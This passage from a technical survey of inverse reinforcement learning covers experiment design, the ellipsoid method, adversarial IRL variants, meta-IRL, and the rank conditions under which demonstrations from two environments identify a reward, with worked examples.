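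An experiment never rules out more after other experiments than it would have before them. Amin and Singh use this property, called submodularity, to bound the number of experiments the greedy algorithm needs. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in m experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after m ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume.

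The guarantee is relative to the available environments, so if two rewards are indistinguishable in all of them, the greedy algorithm cannot tell them apart. Volume is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since a long, thin region has little volume but may contain very different rewards.

They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The score was the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 runs. With a single maze, the error was above 5 for all of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97. The greedy algorithm reached that level after 16 mazes and had an error of 0.27 after 25.

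Most of the improvement over a single maze came simply from using several mazes, and choosing them carefully cut the remaining error by nearly three quarters. The greedy step can't be computed exactly in general, so the program approximated it by comparing 10 sampled mazes and using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate volumes. The proof doesn't cover this approximation. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) returned to the problem of selecting environments for demonstrations.

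### A known reward that changes from task to task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that in each task t a person maximises θ* + R_t, where θ* is a fixed reward the learner doesn't know and R_t is a known reward for that task. In the paper's driving example, R_t rewards the car for completing a parallel park, while θ* covers things that are hard to write down, such as leaving the neighbouring cars room to get out.

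The known part of the reward fixes the scale of θ*, because doubling θ* would change how the person trades courtesy against parking, and so change behaviour in some task. Amin and colleagues prove that two candidates for θ* lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. They remove the constant by setting the reward of one reference state to 0, and assume that the rewards of all other states lie between −1 and 1.

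When the learner chooses the tasks, it can find θ* to accuracy ε with a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. It uses the same environment throughout. In every state, the person can stay or move to the reference state, which has no exit. The person stays in s if θ*(s) + R_t(s) is above zero and leaves if it is below. By changing R_t(s), the learner runs a binary search in all states at once. Eight demonstrations give an accuracy of 0.01.

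This procedure never changes the transition dynamics, so adjusting a known reward can replace changing the environment, provided that the person's available actions offer the right choices. Amin and colleagues add that a slightly longer proof works with only changes of environment and no task rewards.

### How each correction cuts the set of rewards

In the harder version, nature chooses the tasks and may choose the worst ones for the learner. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If a policy's expected reward is more than ε below the best possible, that counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the optimal policy. Otherwise the person shows nothing.

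A policy's visit frequencies x are the discounted share of time it spends in each state, and its value is (θ* + R)·x. Leaving out the reference state gives d unknown numbers, one fewer than the number of states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features.

The learner starts with the cube of all rewards between −1 and 1 and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It uses the centre c as its guess and plans each task with the reward c + R. Suppose this gives a policy x that turns out to be a mistake, and the person demonstrates x*. Then

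(θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε,

because the person's policy really is better by more than ε. The learner chose x because it looked at least as good under the guess, so

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the known reward:

(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and encloses what is left in a new ellipsoid. By a standard result from linear programming, the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. For d = 10, each mistake removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume.

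The shrinking has to stop, because no cut removes a reward very close to the true one. Any discarded θ satisfies (θ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, so (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one state. A small region around θ* always survives, and the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε),

which grows like d² log(d/ε). With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. It holds however many tasks nature sets, whereas the total loss that Ratliff and colleagues allowed for their map planner kept growing with the number of maps.

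Amin and colleagues also prove that nature can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). Each task in their proof tests whether one state's true reward is above or below a threshold. Nature sets the threshold in the middle of the range the learner still considers possible, so the learner is wrong about half the time. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, their argument gives at least 12 mistakes on average, far below 1,570. The factor d appears because nature's tasks test one state at a time, while a learner that sets its own tasks tests all of them at once.

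As with the map planner's bound, a limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the learner finds θ*, since it may face the same task every day. Amin and colleagues prove that c is within ε of θ* once no possible task could produce another mistake, but a learner that cannot choose its tasks cannot make this happen.

They also consider a learner that can choose the task reward but cannot alter the environment. It sets R = −c to cancel its own guess, c. All policies then look equally good to it, so any preference the person still shows reveals an error in c. The accuracy depends on how much visit frequencies differ between policies, and no task reward can help in a direction where they don't differ at all. If the state includes the weather, for example, every policy spends the same share of time in the rain, so the person's choices can't reveal whether they like rain. Rolland and colleagues later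 proved that such exogenous variables prevent full identification with any number of experts. That gap is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather. The result for fixed environments is also hard to use, because the proof requires the learner to break every tie by choosing the worst policy, and a real learner doesn't know which one that is.

### Imperfect demonstrators and recorded paths

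The ellipsoid method assumes less about the person than the binary searches do. Its proof requires only that the demonstration outperform the learner's policy by more than ε. A suboptimal demonstration therefore still provides a valid cut, as long as the learner's mistakes are measured relative to the demonstration rather than the optimal policy.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, make the same point about a linear version of the problem, in which a trainee doctor watches a senior colleague choose treatments. The senior doctor's choice only has to be at least as good as the trainee's by the senior's own standard. They bound the total regret, rather than the number of mistakes, by a constant times d over any number of rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) improves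 the rate to √d for expected regret. Each mistake adds more than ε to the regret, so these results also limit the number of mistakes, but the limit grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, had earlier given a bound that grows only with the square root of the demonstrator's total shortfall.

The 2017 method needs many more demonstrations when they are recorded paths. Amin and colleagues have the person check each action the learner takes and, after a bad one, demonstrate a path from that state, since a path from the usual start might never reach it. One path is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before making a cut. The batch size grows like 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many mistakes per cut. The person must also judge whether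 each action is within ε of optimal, which is demanding in a long task.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contains no experiments. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one referee found it hard to judge whether the approach would be tractable in interesting problems, and another asked for a concrete example. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues adapted the ellipsoid method to problems such as treating sepsis, where a patient's age and weight can affect both the reward and the dynamics. They also developed methods that learn from demonstrations alone, so the doctor need not evaluate the program's policies. Their analysis still assumes known dynamics, which in practice must first be estimated from data.

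Many analysts can neither build environments nor set tasks. For example, an economist studying investors has records only from the markets in which they happened to trade, and cannot have them trade in others. Cao and colleagues, followed by Rolland and colleagues, studied when two such environments are enough to identify the reward.

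## 2017–2023: adversarial and latent-context methods

Most of the methods so far need the transition probabilities of every environment and a planner that can solve each environment many times. Neither is available for a walking robot, because its state is a long list of joint angles and speeds, and nobody can write down the probability of each next state given the motor commands. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups adapted IRL to such problems by using neural networks for the reward and a simulator in place of known dynamics. They mostly collected demonstrations under one set of dynamics, so they had to restrict the reward to reduce its ambiguity.

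### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues call their 2017 algorithm adversarial IRL, or AIRL. It borrows its training scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In AIRL the real examples are the expert's actions, and the fakes come from a policy acting in a simulator. The discriminator has a fixed form:

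D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

D estimates the probability that the expert rather than the policy took action a in state s. The program can compute π(a|s) from its own policy, so it only has to learn f.

Training alternates between two steps. The program runs the policy in the simulator and adjusts f to raise D on the expert's actions and lower it on the policy's. Then it improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Putting in the formula for D turns this into

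f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π over the policy's actions is the entropy bonus with λ = 1, so f acts as the reward and the policy moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f. The transition probabilities don't appear in these formulas and only affect which states the policy reaches in simulation.

Training settles when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. D is then ½ everywhere, which means that f = log π. This is the reward r' from the two-state world, under which an agent repeats the expert's button presses whatever they do. Fu and colleagues avoid it by letting f depend on the next state and splitting it into two parts:

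f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The network g is the candidate reward, and it receives only the current state. The network h is there to absorb the shaping term.

In the two-state world, log π is −1.24 for staying in A, −0.34 for moving from A to B, and −0.34 for staying in B. The two actions in A differ only in the term γh(s'), so 0.9 (h(B) − h(A)) = 0.9, and h(B) is 1 higher than h(A). Comparing the two "stay" actions gives g(B) − g(A) − 0.1 (h(B) − h(A)) = 0.9, so g(B) is also 1 higher than g(A). The true rewards are 0 and 1, and the true soft values are 12.41 and 13.41. Demonstrations from one environment are therefore enough here for the networks g and h to recover the reward and the soft values, each up to an additive constant.

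### When one environment is enough

Fu and colleagues prove that this works whenever three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, every action must have exactly one outcome, and all the states must be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof is short. With a state-only reward r and soft value function V, the expert's log π equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) and rearranging gives

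g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ ( V(s') − h(s') ).

The left side doesn't depend on s', so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Because the states are linked, V − h is the same at all states. Hence h equals V up to a constant, and g equals r up to a constant.

Without these links, a false reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose a robot on a chequered floor must move to a neighbouring tile at every step. Black tiles then lead only to white ones and white only to black, so no black tile is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, a false reward could add 1 to the true reward on every black tile and subtract 0.9 on every white tile. The discounted changes add up to 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − … = 1 along any path that starts on black, and to 0 along any path that starts on white. The robot's route doesn't affect these totals, so the false reward fits the demonstrations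 perfectly, even though it depends only on the state. If the robot later gains the ability to stand still, the false reward gives it an extra 1 for each step it stays on a black tile. Allowing it to stand still during the demonstrations would have removed the problem, and Fu and colleagues suggest this kind of self-transition as one way to meet the condition.

Random transitions weaken the result. Suppose the state includes the weather, and each day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy whatever the agent does. Adding 0.55 to the reward of every sunny state and subtracting 0.45 from every rainy one is a shaping term (take w = 1 for sun and 0 for rain), so it leaves behaviour unchanged. This term depends only on the state, and sunny and rainy states are linked because either can follow the same day. Fu and colleagues state one version of their theorem for any dynamics with linked states,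 but their proof assumes that equal averages over the next states imply equal values at each next state, which is true only when each action has one outcome.

The discriminator also fits less well when transitions are random. The best f is still log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on the next state s', but the term γh(s') does. Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy single-sample estimate in that case.

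Their hardest transfer test used a simulated four-legged "ant". After the ant learned to run, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The state-only reward transferred to the altered ant, and a new policy trained on it made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. This policy scored 130.3, well under half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy learned with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that imitates without recovering a reward, scored −58.8 when copied to the altered ant.

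### Rewards that depend on actions

Many tasks have rewards that depend on the action, if only because effort lowers the reward. Suppose pressing "switch" in the two-state world lowers the reward by 0.5. The expert now leaves A less often and stays in B more often. For a state-only g, the expert's choices in A and in B imply values of h(B) − h(A) that differ by 1.1, so no state-only reward fits the demonstrations. The analyst could at least notice this, because the learned policy would fail to match the expert even in the training environment.

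Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, where the dynamics never changed, show a similar pattern. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a reward over states and actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1811.2. The gap was smaller on the intact ant, where AIRL scored 1238.6 with the state-action reward and 1089.3 with the state-only one. Fu and colleagues do not explain the half-cheetah gap, but that task normally includes a penalty for large motor commands, which may be part of the reason.

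Luo, Cao and Yu argue in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) that the state-only assumption is too strict for many environments. Their method, DARL, keeps a reward over states and actions but limits the information it can encode about where each action leads, which it would need in order to contain a shaping term. DARL passes the state and the action through two separate encoders and gives the discriminator only their outputs, z. Another network predicts the next state from z, and the encoders learn to make its prediction of the real next state no better than its prediction of one picked at random from the data. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had also kept a reward over states and actions. It paired the reward with a shaping function based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence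 what happens next.

DARL also addresses a second weakness of adversarial training. The discriminator learns to tell the expert from the current policy and gradually forgets earlier, worse policies. Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on the half-cheetah and found that the final discriminator gave higher rewards to bad running than to good running. This is a serious problem for transfer, because the reward is tested by training a new policy from scratch, and that policy performs badly at first. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) had reported the same problem with AIRL. Training a new policy on its reward failed from most random starting points, even where the policy trained alongside the reward did well. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in behaviour from the previous 20 rounds of training. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator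 every 5 rounds over 500 rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies.

Luo and colleagues trained each reward on four simulated robots under normal gravity, then used it to train new policies under 20 gravity settings drawn from about half to nearly twice normal strength. They measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. DARL's reward agreed with the true reward 91 to 94 per cent of the time. AIRL's agreed 29 to 61 per cent of the time with a state-only reward and 24 to 53 per cent with a state-action reward. In several cases this was no better than guessing. Policies trained with DARL performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

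Part of this lead comes from the averaging, since the baselines used only their final discriminators. The encoders matter too. Without the penalty on next-state information, DARL still learned in the original half-cheetah environment but learned nothing under changed gravity. Too strong a penalty also hurt, because it removed information that the reward needs. In the two-state world, the state and action together determine the next state, so an encoding that hides the next state has to blur one of them, which is a problem if the true reward depends on both.

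Demonstrations from one environment leave one number undetermined in each state. DARL sets that number through its encoders' penalty, which amounts to assuming that the true reward needs little information about the next state. Luo and colleagues nevertheless write that DARL requires no assumption about the reward. They have no theorem for when the penalty picks the true reward. Changing gravity also alters a robot's dynamics less drastically than moving a wall or swapping two buttons.

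### Learning from many tasks

AIRL and DARL learn one reward from scratch, which takes many demonstrations. Meta-IRL first trains on related IRL problems, so that a new one needs only a few demonstrations. These problems usually differ in their goals, and varying the goal does not remove the ambiguity that comes from having only one set of dynamics.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting values θ for a reward network such that a little training on a new task goes a long way. Their method, MandRIL, splits the demonstrations of each training task in two. It takes a gradient step on the first part,

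φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ),

and then adjusts θ to reduce the error of the adapted reward, with parameters φ, on the second part. The error L is the one from maximum-entropy IRL, so the program has to solve each environment at every step and differentiate through the solution. This limits MandRIL to known dynamics and finite sets of states.

MandRIL's tasks differ in both goal and map. In one experiment, each task used three of 100 cartoon objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles, placed on a map of mixed terrain. The researchers adapted the reward using a few demonstrations on one arrangement of the objects, then tested it on a new arrangement. In another experiment, an agent in simulated houses had to find an object or carry it to a different place. With five demonstrations of each new task in unseen houses, MandRIL's rewards led to success in 82.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 76.5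 per cent for training from scratch.

Pre-training one reward on all the tasks together and then adjusting it scored 73.3 per cent, worse than starting from scratch. This approach is similar to the earlier method of summing the gradients from every map, and it fails here because the tasks have different goals.

Gleave and Habryka found the same thing in a simpler setting, where tasks have the same transitions and differ only in their reward. They used a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver, one liked gold, and one liked both. Their program learned a separate reward for each demonstrator and penalised each reward's squared distance from the average of the three. With 1,000 demonstrations from two of the demonstrators, it needed only two from the third to find a near-optimal policy in all five runs. A program that learned from the third demonstrator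 alone needed at least 50 in its best run. A program that pooled all the demonstrations under one reward did well for the demonstrator who liked both metals but never earned a positive total reward for either of the others.

They also tried to meta-learn the starting values of AIRL's reward network by repeatedly moving them part of the way towards the values reached after training on one task. They tested this on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side, one giving a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100. When the good flag stayed on the same side, both AIRL and the meta-learned version worked. When it changed sides at random each episode, AIRL did not reliably find a good solution, even with 100 demonstrations of a single task, so the meta-learning had few good solutions to learn from. They suspect that AIRL works only when the expert has one main way of acting.

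Another approach keeps the network's parameters fixed after training and adds an input, called a context, that describes the task. Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, train a policy that takes the context along with the state. They report that it matches or beats Meta-DAgger, a method that queries experts during training, and that it can learn from demonstrations that record only states. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the context in this family of methods as representing whatever differs between the tasks, which could be the starting states, the dynamics or the reward. Whether varying the context can tell us anything about a shared reward depends on which of these it represents.

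### Inferring the goal from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduces PEMIRL, which combines AIRL with an unobserved context m for each task, such as the position of a goal in a maze. The demonstrations it learns from cover different tasks but are not labeled by task. The true reward r(s,a,m) depends on m, but the transition dynamics do not, so all the training demonstrations come from one environment with different goals.

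PEMIRL trains three networks:

- an inference model q(m|τ), which guesses the context from a recorded path τ
- a reward f(s,a,m)
- a policy π(a|s,m)

Adding m as an input to AIRL would not be enough, because the learned reward and policy could end up not depending on it. Suppose half the demonstrations go to a goal on the left and half to a goal on the right, and q draws its guess of m from the same distribution for both. Then for every value of m, the expert data is the same mixture of left and right demonstrations. The best policy against the discriminator is also a mixture, whatever m is, so using m improves neither the reward nor the policy. Nothing in AIRL's objective would push q away from these random guesses.

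Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between the context and the path,

I(m;τ) = E[ log p(m|τ) − log p(m) ],

which measures how much a path reveals about the context that produced it. The expectation is over paths that the learned reward would generate. Nobody can compute the true posterior p(m|τ), so they ask q to approximate it, and penalise the gap between the two, E[ log p(m|τ) − log q(m|τ) ]. When they subtract this penalty from the mutual information with a weight of 1, the unknown posterior cancels. Since log p(m) is a constant on average, what remains to maximise is

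−E_m KL( p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m) ) + E_{m, τ~p_f(τ|m)} log q(m|τ).

The KL term measures how far the distribution of paths under the learned reward, p_f, is from the distribution of the expert's paths, p_E. This term is ordinary IRL, applied separately to each context. For the other term, the program picks a context, generates a path under the reward for that context, and measures how well q predicts the context from the path. With two equally likely goals, if the reward ignores the context m, q can do no better than chance, and the average of log q is at most log ½ ≈ −0.69. If the reward sends the agent left in one context and right in the other, q can predict the context with certainty, and the average rises to 0.

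The term could also make the reward differ between goals in ways the expert's paths don't show, because it favours any difference that makes the goals easier to tell apart. Yu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations and use q to infer a context for each demonstration in the first batch.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with each of these contexts, keeping the context fixed for a whole path.
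3. Adjust q so that it recovers the contexts from the simulated paths more accurately.
4. Adjust f in the direction of the information term, which raises the reward along paths whose context q recognises easily and lowers it along the others.
5. Adjust f as AIRL does, to tell the policy's paths from the second batch of demonstrations, with contexts that q infers for that batch.
6. Improve the policy with the current reward.

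Step 1 also removes the need to know how common each goal is. Once q is accurate, drawing a demonstration at random and inferring its context gives contexts in roughly the right proportions. Only step 3 trains the inference model q, so without the information term q would keep its initial parameters.

For a new task, the program infers a context from a single demonstration, plugs it into f, and trains a new policy on the resulting reward.

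Steps 3 and 4 use paths from the policy in place of paths from p_f, the distribution in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the two distributions match once the policy is optimal, but their Lemma 1 assumes deterministic dynamics. With random transitions, p_f gives extra weight to high-reward outcomes. For example, if a gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, the soft-optimal agent values it at the average, 5, while an agent that behaved according to p_f would value it at log(½e¹⁰ + ½), or about 9.3. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 path formula has the same limitation.

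### A moved barrier and a disabled ant

PEMIRL varies the goal during training and changes the dynamics only at test time. Yu and colleagues reused two of Fu and colleagues' tests. In the maze test, they gave the program one demonstration of reaching a new goal, then moved the barrier to the other side. In the other test, they disabled the ant's front legs after it had learned to walk forwards or backwards. The table gives average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

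| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, imitation learning with a context | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Copied policy, PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

PEMIRL's own policy does as badly in the changed maze as the other copied policies, but a new policy trained on the reward PEMIRL learned closes about 85 per cent of the gap between AIRL's score and the expert's. On the ant task, the new policy reaches less than half of the expert's score.

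AIRL does badly here because it has no context and learns one average reward for all the goals. Its rewards can still work when the dynamics change. With only one goal to learn, Fu and colleagues' state-only reward reached 41 per cent of the achievable score on the disabled ant, compared with 46 per cent for PEMIRL's. The ant is also an easy test of the context, because it has only two tasks, forwards and backwards. The maze is harder, with 100 training goals and 30 new test goals.

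The appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper explains why the reward transfers. The general method allows a reward f(s,a,m), but in the experiments they use

f = r(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m).

PEMIRL keeps AIRL's split between a reward network and a shaping network and gives both the goal variable m, so the reward itself depends only on the state and the goal. Training on many goals doesn't remove the reward ambiguity, so PEMIRL's transfer depends on the state-only restriction and on Fu and colleagues' conditions for it, applied to each goal separately. If the expert disliked certain actions, or if the training maze left some states unlinked, more goals would not help.

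Removing the information term lowered PEMIRL's score on the moved-barrier maze from −14.13 to −39.24, which is worse than the score of the copied policies. The −14.13 run used a three-dimensional context. Yu and colleagues describe the maze as the same one used for their main result, where PEMIRL scored −9.04, and they do not explain the difference. With one- and five-dimensional contexts, PEMIRL scored −10.58 and −15.41, so the method is not very sensitive to the number of dimensions.

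They also tested a version of the 60 by 100 cm maze with random transitions, in which each step landed around its target with a standard deviation of 1 cm. PEMIRL scored −17.39, compared with −30.58 for imitation learning with a context, which suggests that a little noise does not break the method. But small, symmetrical noise gives the agent no reason to take risks, so the experiment doesn't test the situations in which Lemma 1 is seriously wrong.

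Learning from one demonstration still takes a lot of simulation. In the changed maze, the new policy needed 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million for a policy trained on the true reward. For the disabled ant, the figures were 18 million and 15 million. Using the learned reward therefore requires a simulator of the new dynamics or a safe way to practise in them, but no expert demonstrations there.

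### Contexts that describe the dynamics

Chen and colleagues let the dynamics vary during training as well. In their method, MH-AIRL, tasks share their states and actions but may differ in their starting states, transition dynamics and reward. A context C enters all three, so the model gives a path the probability

P(τ|C) ∝ μ(s₀|C) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,C) exp r(s_t,a_t|C),

where μ is the distribution of starting states. The policy has two levels, one that chooses a skill and one that carries it out, and the program works out both the skills and the contexts from unlabelled demonstrations. It uses an information term for the context, as PEMIRL does, and another for the skills.

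One of the four test problems for MH-AIRL changes only the dynamics. A simulated walker must always accelerate to a speed of 2, slow to 0 and then accelerate to 4, but its mass varies from task to task. On new masses, MH-AIRL scored 357.59, compared with 399.95 for the expert and 225.48 for the same method without a context. Knowing the context therefore greatly helps a policy control bodies of different masses.

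This tests the policy, though, not the reward. The program received each new walker's context and applied its existing policy. The researchers did not train a new policy on the learned reward. They did transfer the low-level skills to two unfamiliar mazes, where the skills sped up learning, but that learning used a reward the researchers supplied.

MH-AIRL's reward would be hard to transfer. It takes C as an input, so it can differ for every mass even though the true goal is the same. It also depends on which skill the agent has chosen, so a new agent would need the same skills to use the reward.

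In the two-state world, a reward that receives information about the dynamics can copy the policy for each environment. Let C = 1 stand for the original wiring and C = 2 for the crossed wires. The reward log π(a|s,C) fits the demonstrations in both environments perfectly, because in A it gives the higher reward to "switch" when C = 1 and to "stay" when C = 2. In a third environment, this reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate to a new value of C. A reward that cannot depend on C has to fit both sets of demonstrations with the same four numbers, which log π for the original wiring cannot do. Pooling demonstrations from several dynamics helps only because of this constraint, and letting the reward depend on C removes it.

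Unlike the reward, the value function has to be learned separately for each environment. Suppose a different fault makes both buttons in B lead back to A, while A works as before. The true reward is unchanged, but B is now less valuable because the agent can never stay there. The soft value of B exceeds that of A by 0.66, compared with 1.00 in the original wiring. The shaping network h has to match these values, so a single h cannot fit both environments, and training would distort the reward or fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

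A model that shares its reward across dynamics should therefore split the context into two parts, m for the goal and c for the dynamics, and use them like this:

f = g(s,a,m) + γh(s',m,c) − h(s,m,c), with a policy π(a|s,m,c).

The policy and h receive all the inputs, while the reward g receives the goal m but not the dynamics. If all demonstrators have the same goal, m drops out and g is a single shared reward. Here g can depend on the action, because sharing it across dynamics can partly replace AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards. Later versions of AIRL for several environments similarly use one reward network, while TraIRL and ConTraIRL learn state features that stay the same across dynamics.

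A driver who wants to go more slowly on ice doesn't break this rule, as long as the state records the condition of the road. The reward can then depend on ice, just as it depended on grass and road for the outdoor robots, without needing a label for the whole environment.

Keeping c out of the reward is harder when the program infers the context itself. A recorded path contains evidence of both the goal and the dynamics, since it shows where the expert went and where each action led. If the heavier walkers in the training data always had slower target speeds, the inferred m could encode mass instead of target speed, and the reward would then depend on the dynamics. The demonstrations could not reveal this mistake, because either encoding would fit them. To separate goal from dynamics, the data must include the same goal under different dynamics, and the program needs some way to identify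 which demonstrations share a goal.

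## 2021–2022: when two environments determine the reward

Demonstrations from one soft-optimal expert determine the reward only up to one unknown number per state. Cao and colleagues proved this in 2021 and also worked out when demonstrations in a second environment determine those numbers. Their two experts share a reward r(s,a), which may depend on the action, and nobody has to design the environments.

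### The value-distinguishing condition

A false reward that fits both experts must differ from the true one by a shaping term in each environment, and Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition on the pair. Take two environments with the same states and actions, dynamics T₁ and T₂, and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equations

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s' T₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s'), for every s and a,

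hold only when w₁ or w₂ is a constant function. Constants always solve them. If w₁ is c/(1 − γ₁) in every state and w₂ is c/(1 − γ₂), both sides equal c. The condition says that there are no other solutions.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for a value-distinguishing pair of environments, the two experts' policies either determine the reward up to a constant or fit no common reward. If they fit no common reward, the experts have different rewards or at least one of them is not soft-optimal.

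A second environment helps because an expert's preference for an action depends on both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. Suppose someone disconnects both buttons in the two-state world, so the agent stays put whichever it presses. The agent then presses each button half the time, which shows that the two buttons give the same immediate reward. In the original world it leaves A with probability 0.711, so the log-odds of switching are 0.9. Since the immediate rewards are equal, this preference comes entirely from 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)), so V(B) must be exactly 1 more than V(A).

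Amin and Singh's experimenter needed many carefully built environments because a strict maximiser's behaviour shows only which actions are optimal in each state. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities also show how strongly it prefers one action over another, so two environments that the experimenter did not choose can be enough to determine the reward.

### The rank condition

Rolland and colleagues objected that the value-distinguishing condition is hard to verify, because it concerns every possible pair of functions, and that Cao and colleagues did not check it in their experiments. In 2022, Rolland's group derived an equivalent test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities.

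Each expert's policy gives a formula for the same reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s' T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

The observer knows everything on the right except the two soft value functions. Write T₁(a) for the |S| × |S| matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a, and I for the identity matrix. Setting the two formulas equal gives, for each action,

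(I − γ₁T₁(a)) v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂(a)) v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

This is a set of |S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Stacking the sets for all actions gives |A||S| equations, and whether they have one solution depends on the matrix

```
M =  [ I − γ₁T₁(a₁)     I − γ₂T₂(a₁) ]
     [      ⋮                ⋮       ]
     [ I − γ₁T₁(a_k)    I − γ₂T₂(a_k) ]
```

where k is the number of actions. The right-hand block has a minus sign in the equations, but changing the sign of a column doesn't affect the rank. The rank of M is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, and so the number of unknowns that the equations can fix.

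M has 2|S| columns, but its rank is at most 2|S| − 1. Adding a constant c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either policy, so the equations never have a unique solution. If M has rank 2|S| − 1, the reward is identified up to a constant.

If the rank is lower, the observer can add another pair (w₁, w₂) to the value functions and still satisfy the equations. This pair can't consist of constants, because the only constants that solve the equations are the ones just described. It therefore changes the reward by more than a constant, and the changed reward still fits both experts. So the rank condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

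The test also shows why the expert needs more than one action. With one action, there are only |S| equations for 2|S| unknowns. Each additional action adds |S| equations, so with two actions there are as many equations as unknowns.

To compute the reward, the observer sets one entry of v₁ to zero, solves the stacked equations for the rest, and puts v₁ into the first formula. As a check, putting v₂ into the second formula must give the same reward. The published pseudocode needs two corrections. It inverts a rank-deficient matrix, which has no inverse, and its last line gives the two value terms the wrong signs.

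### A switch that works half the time

In the first environment of the two-state world, both buttons work. In the second, "stay" works as before, but "switch" moves the agent only half the time. The rewards are still 0 in A and 1 in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

In the second environment the expert leaves A with probability 0.694, slightly less than 0.711, and stays in B with the same probability. The observer sees these policies and writes one equation for each state and action.

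| State and action | log π₁ | log π₂ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.2412 | −1.1837 | 0.1 v₁(A) − 0.1 v₂(A) = 0.0575 |
| A, switch | −0.3412 | −0.3655 | v₁(A) − 0.9 v₁(B) − 0.55 v₂(A) + 0.45 v₂(B) = −0.0243 |
| B, stay | −0.3412 | −0.3655 | 0.1 v₁(B) − 0.1 v₂(B) = −0.0243 |
| B, switch | −1.2412 | −1.1837 | v₁(B) − 0.9 v₁(A) − 0.55 v₂(B) + 0.45 v₂(A) = 0.0575 |

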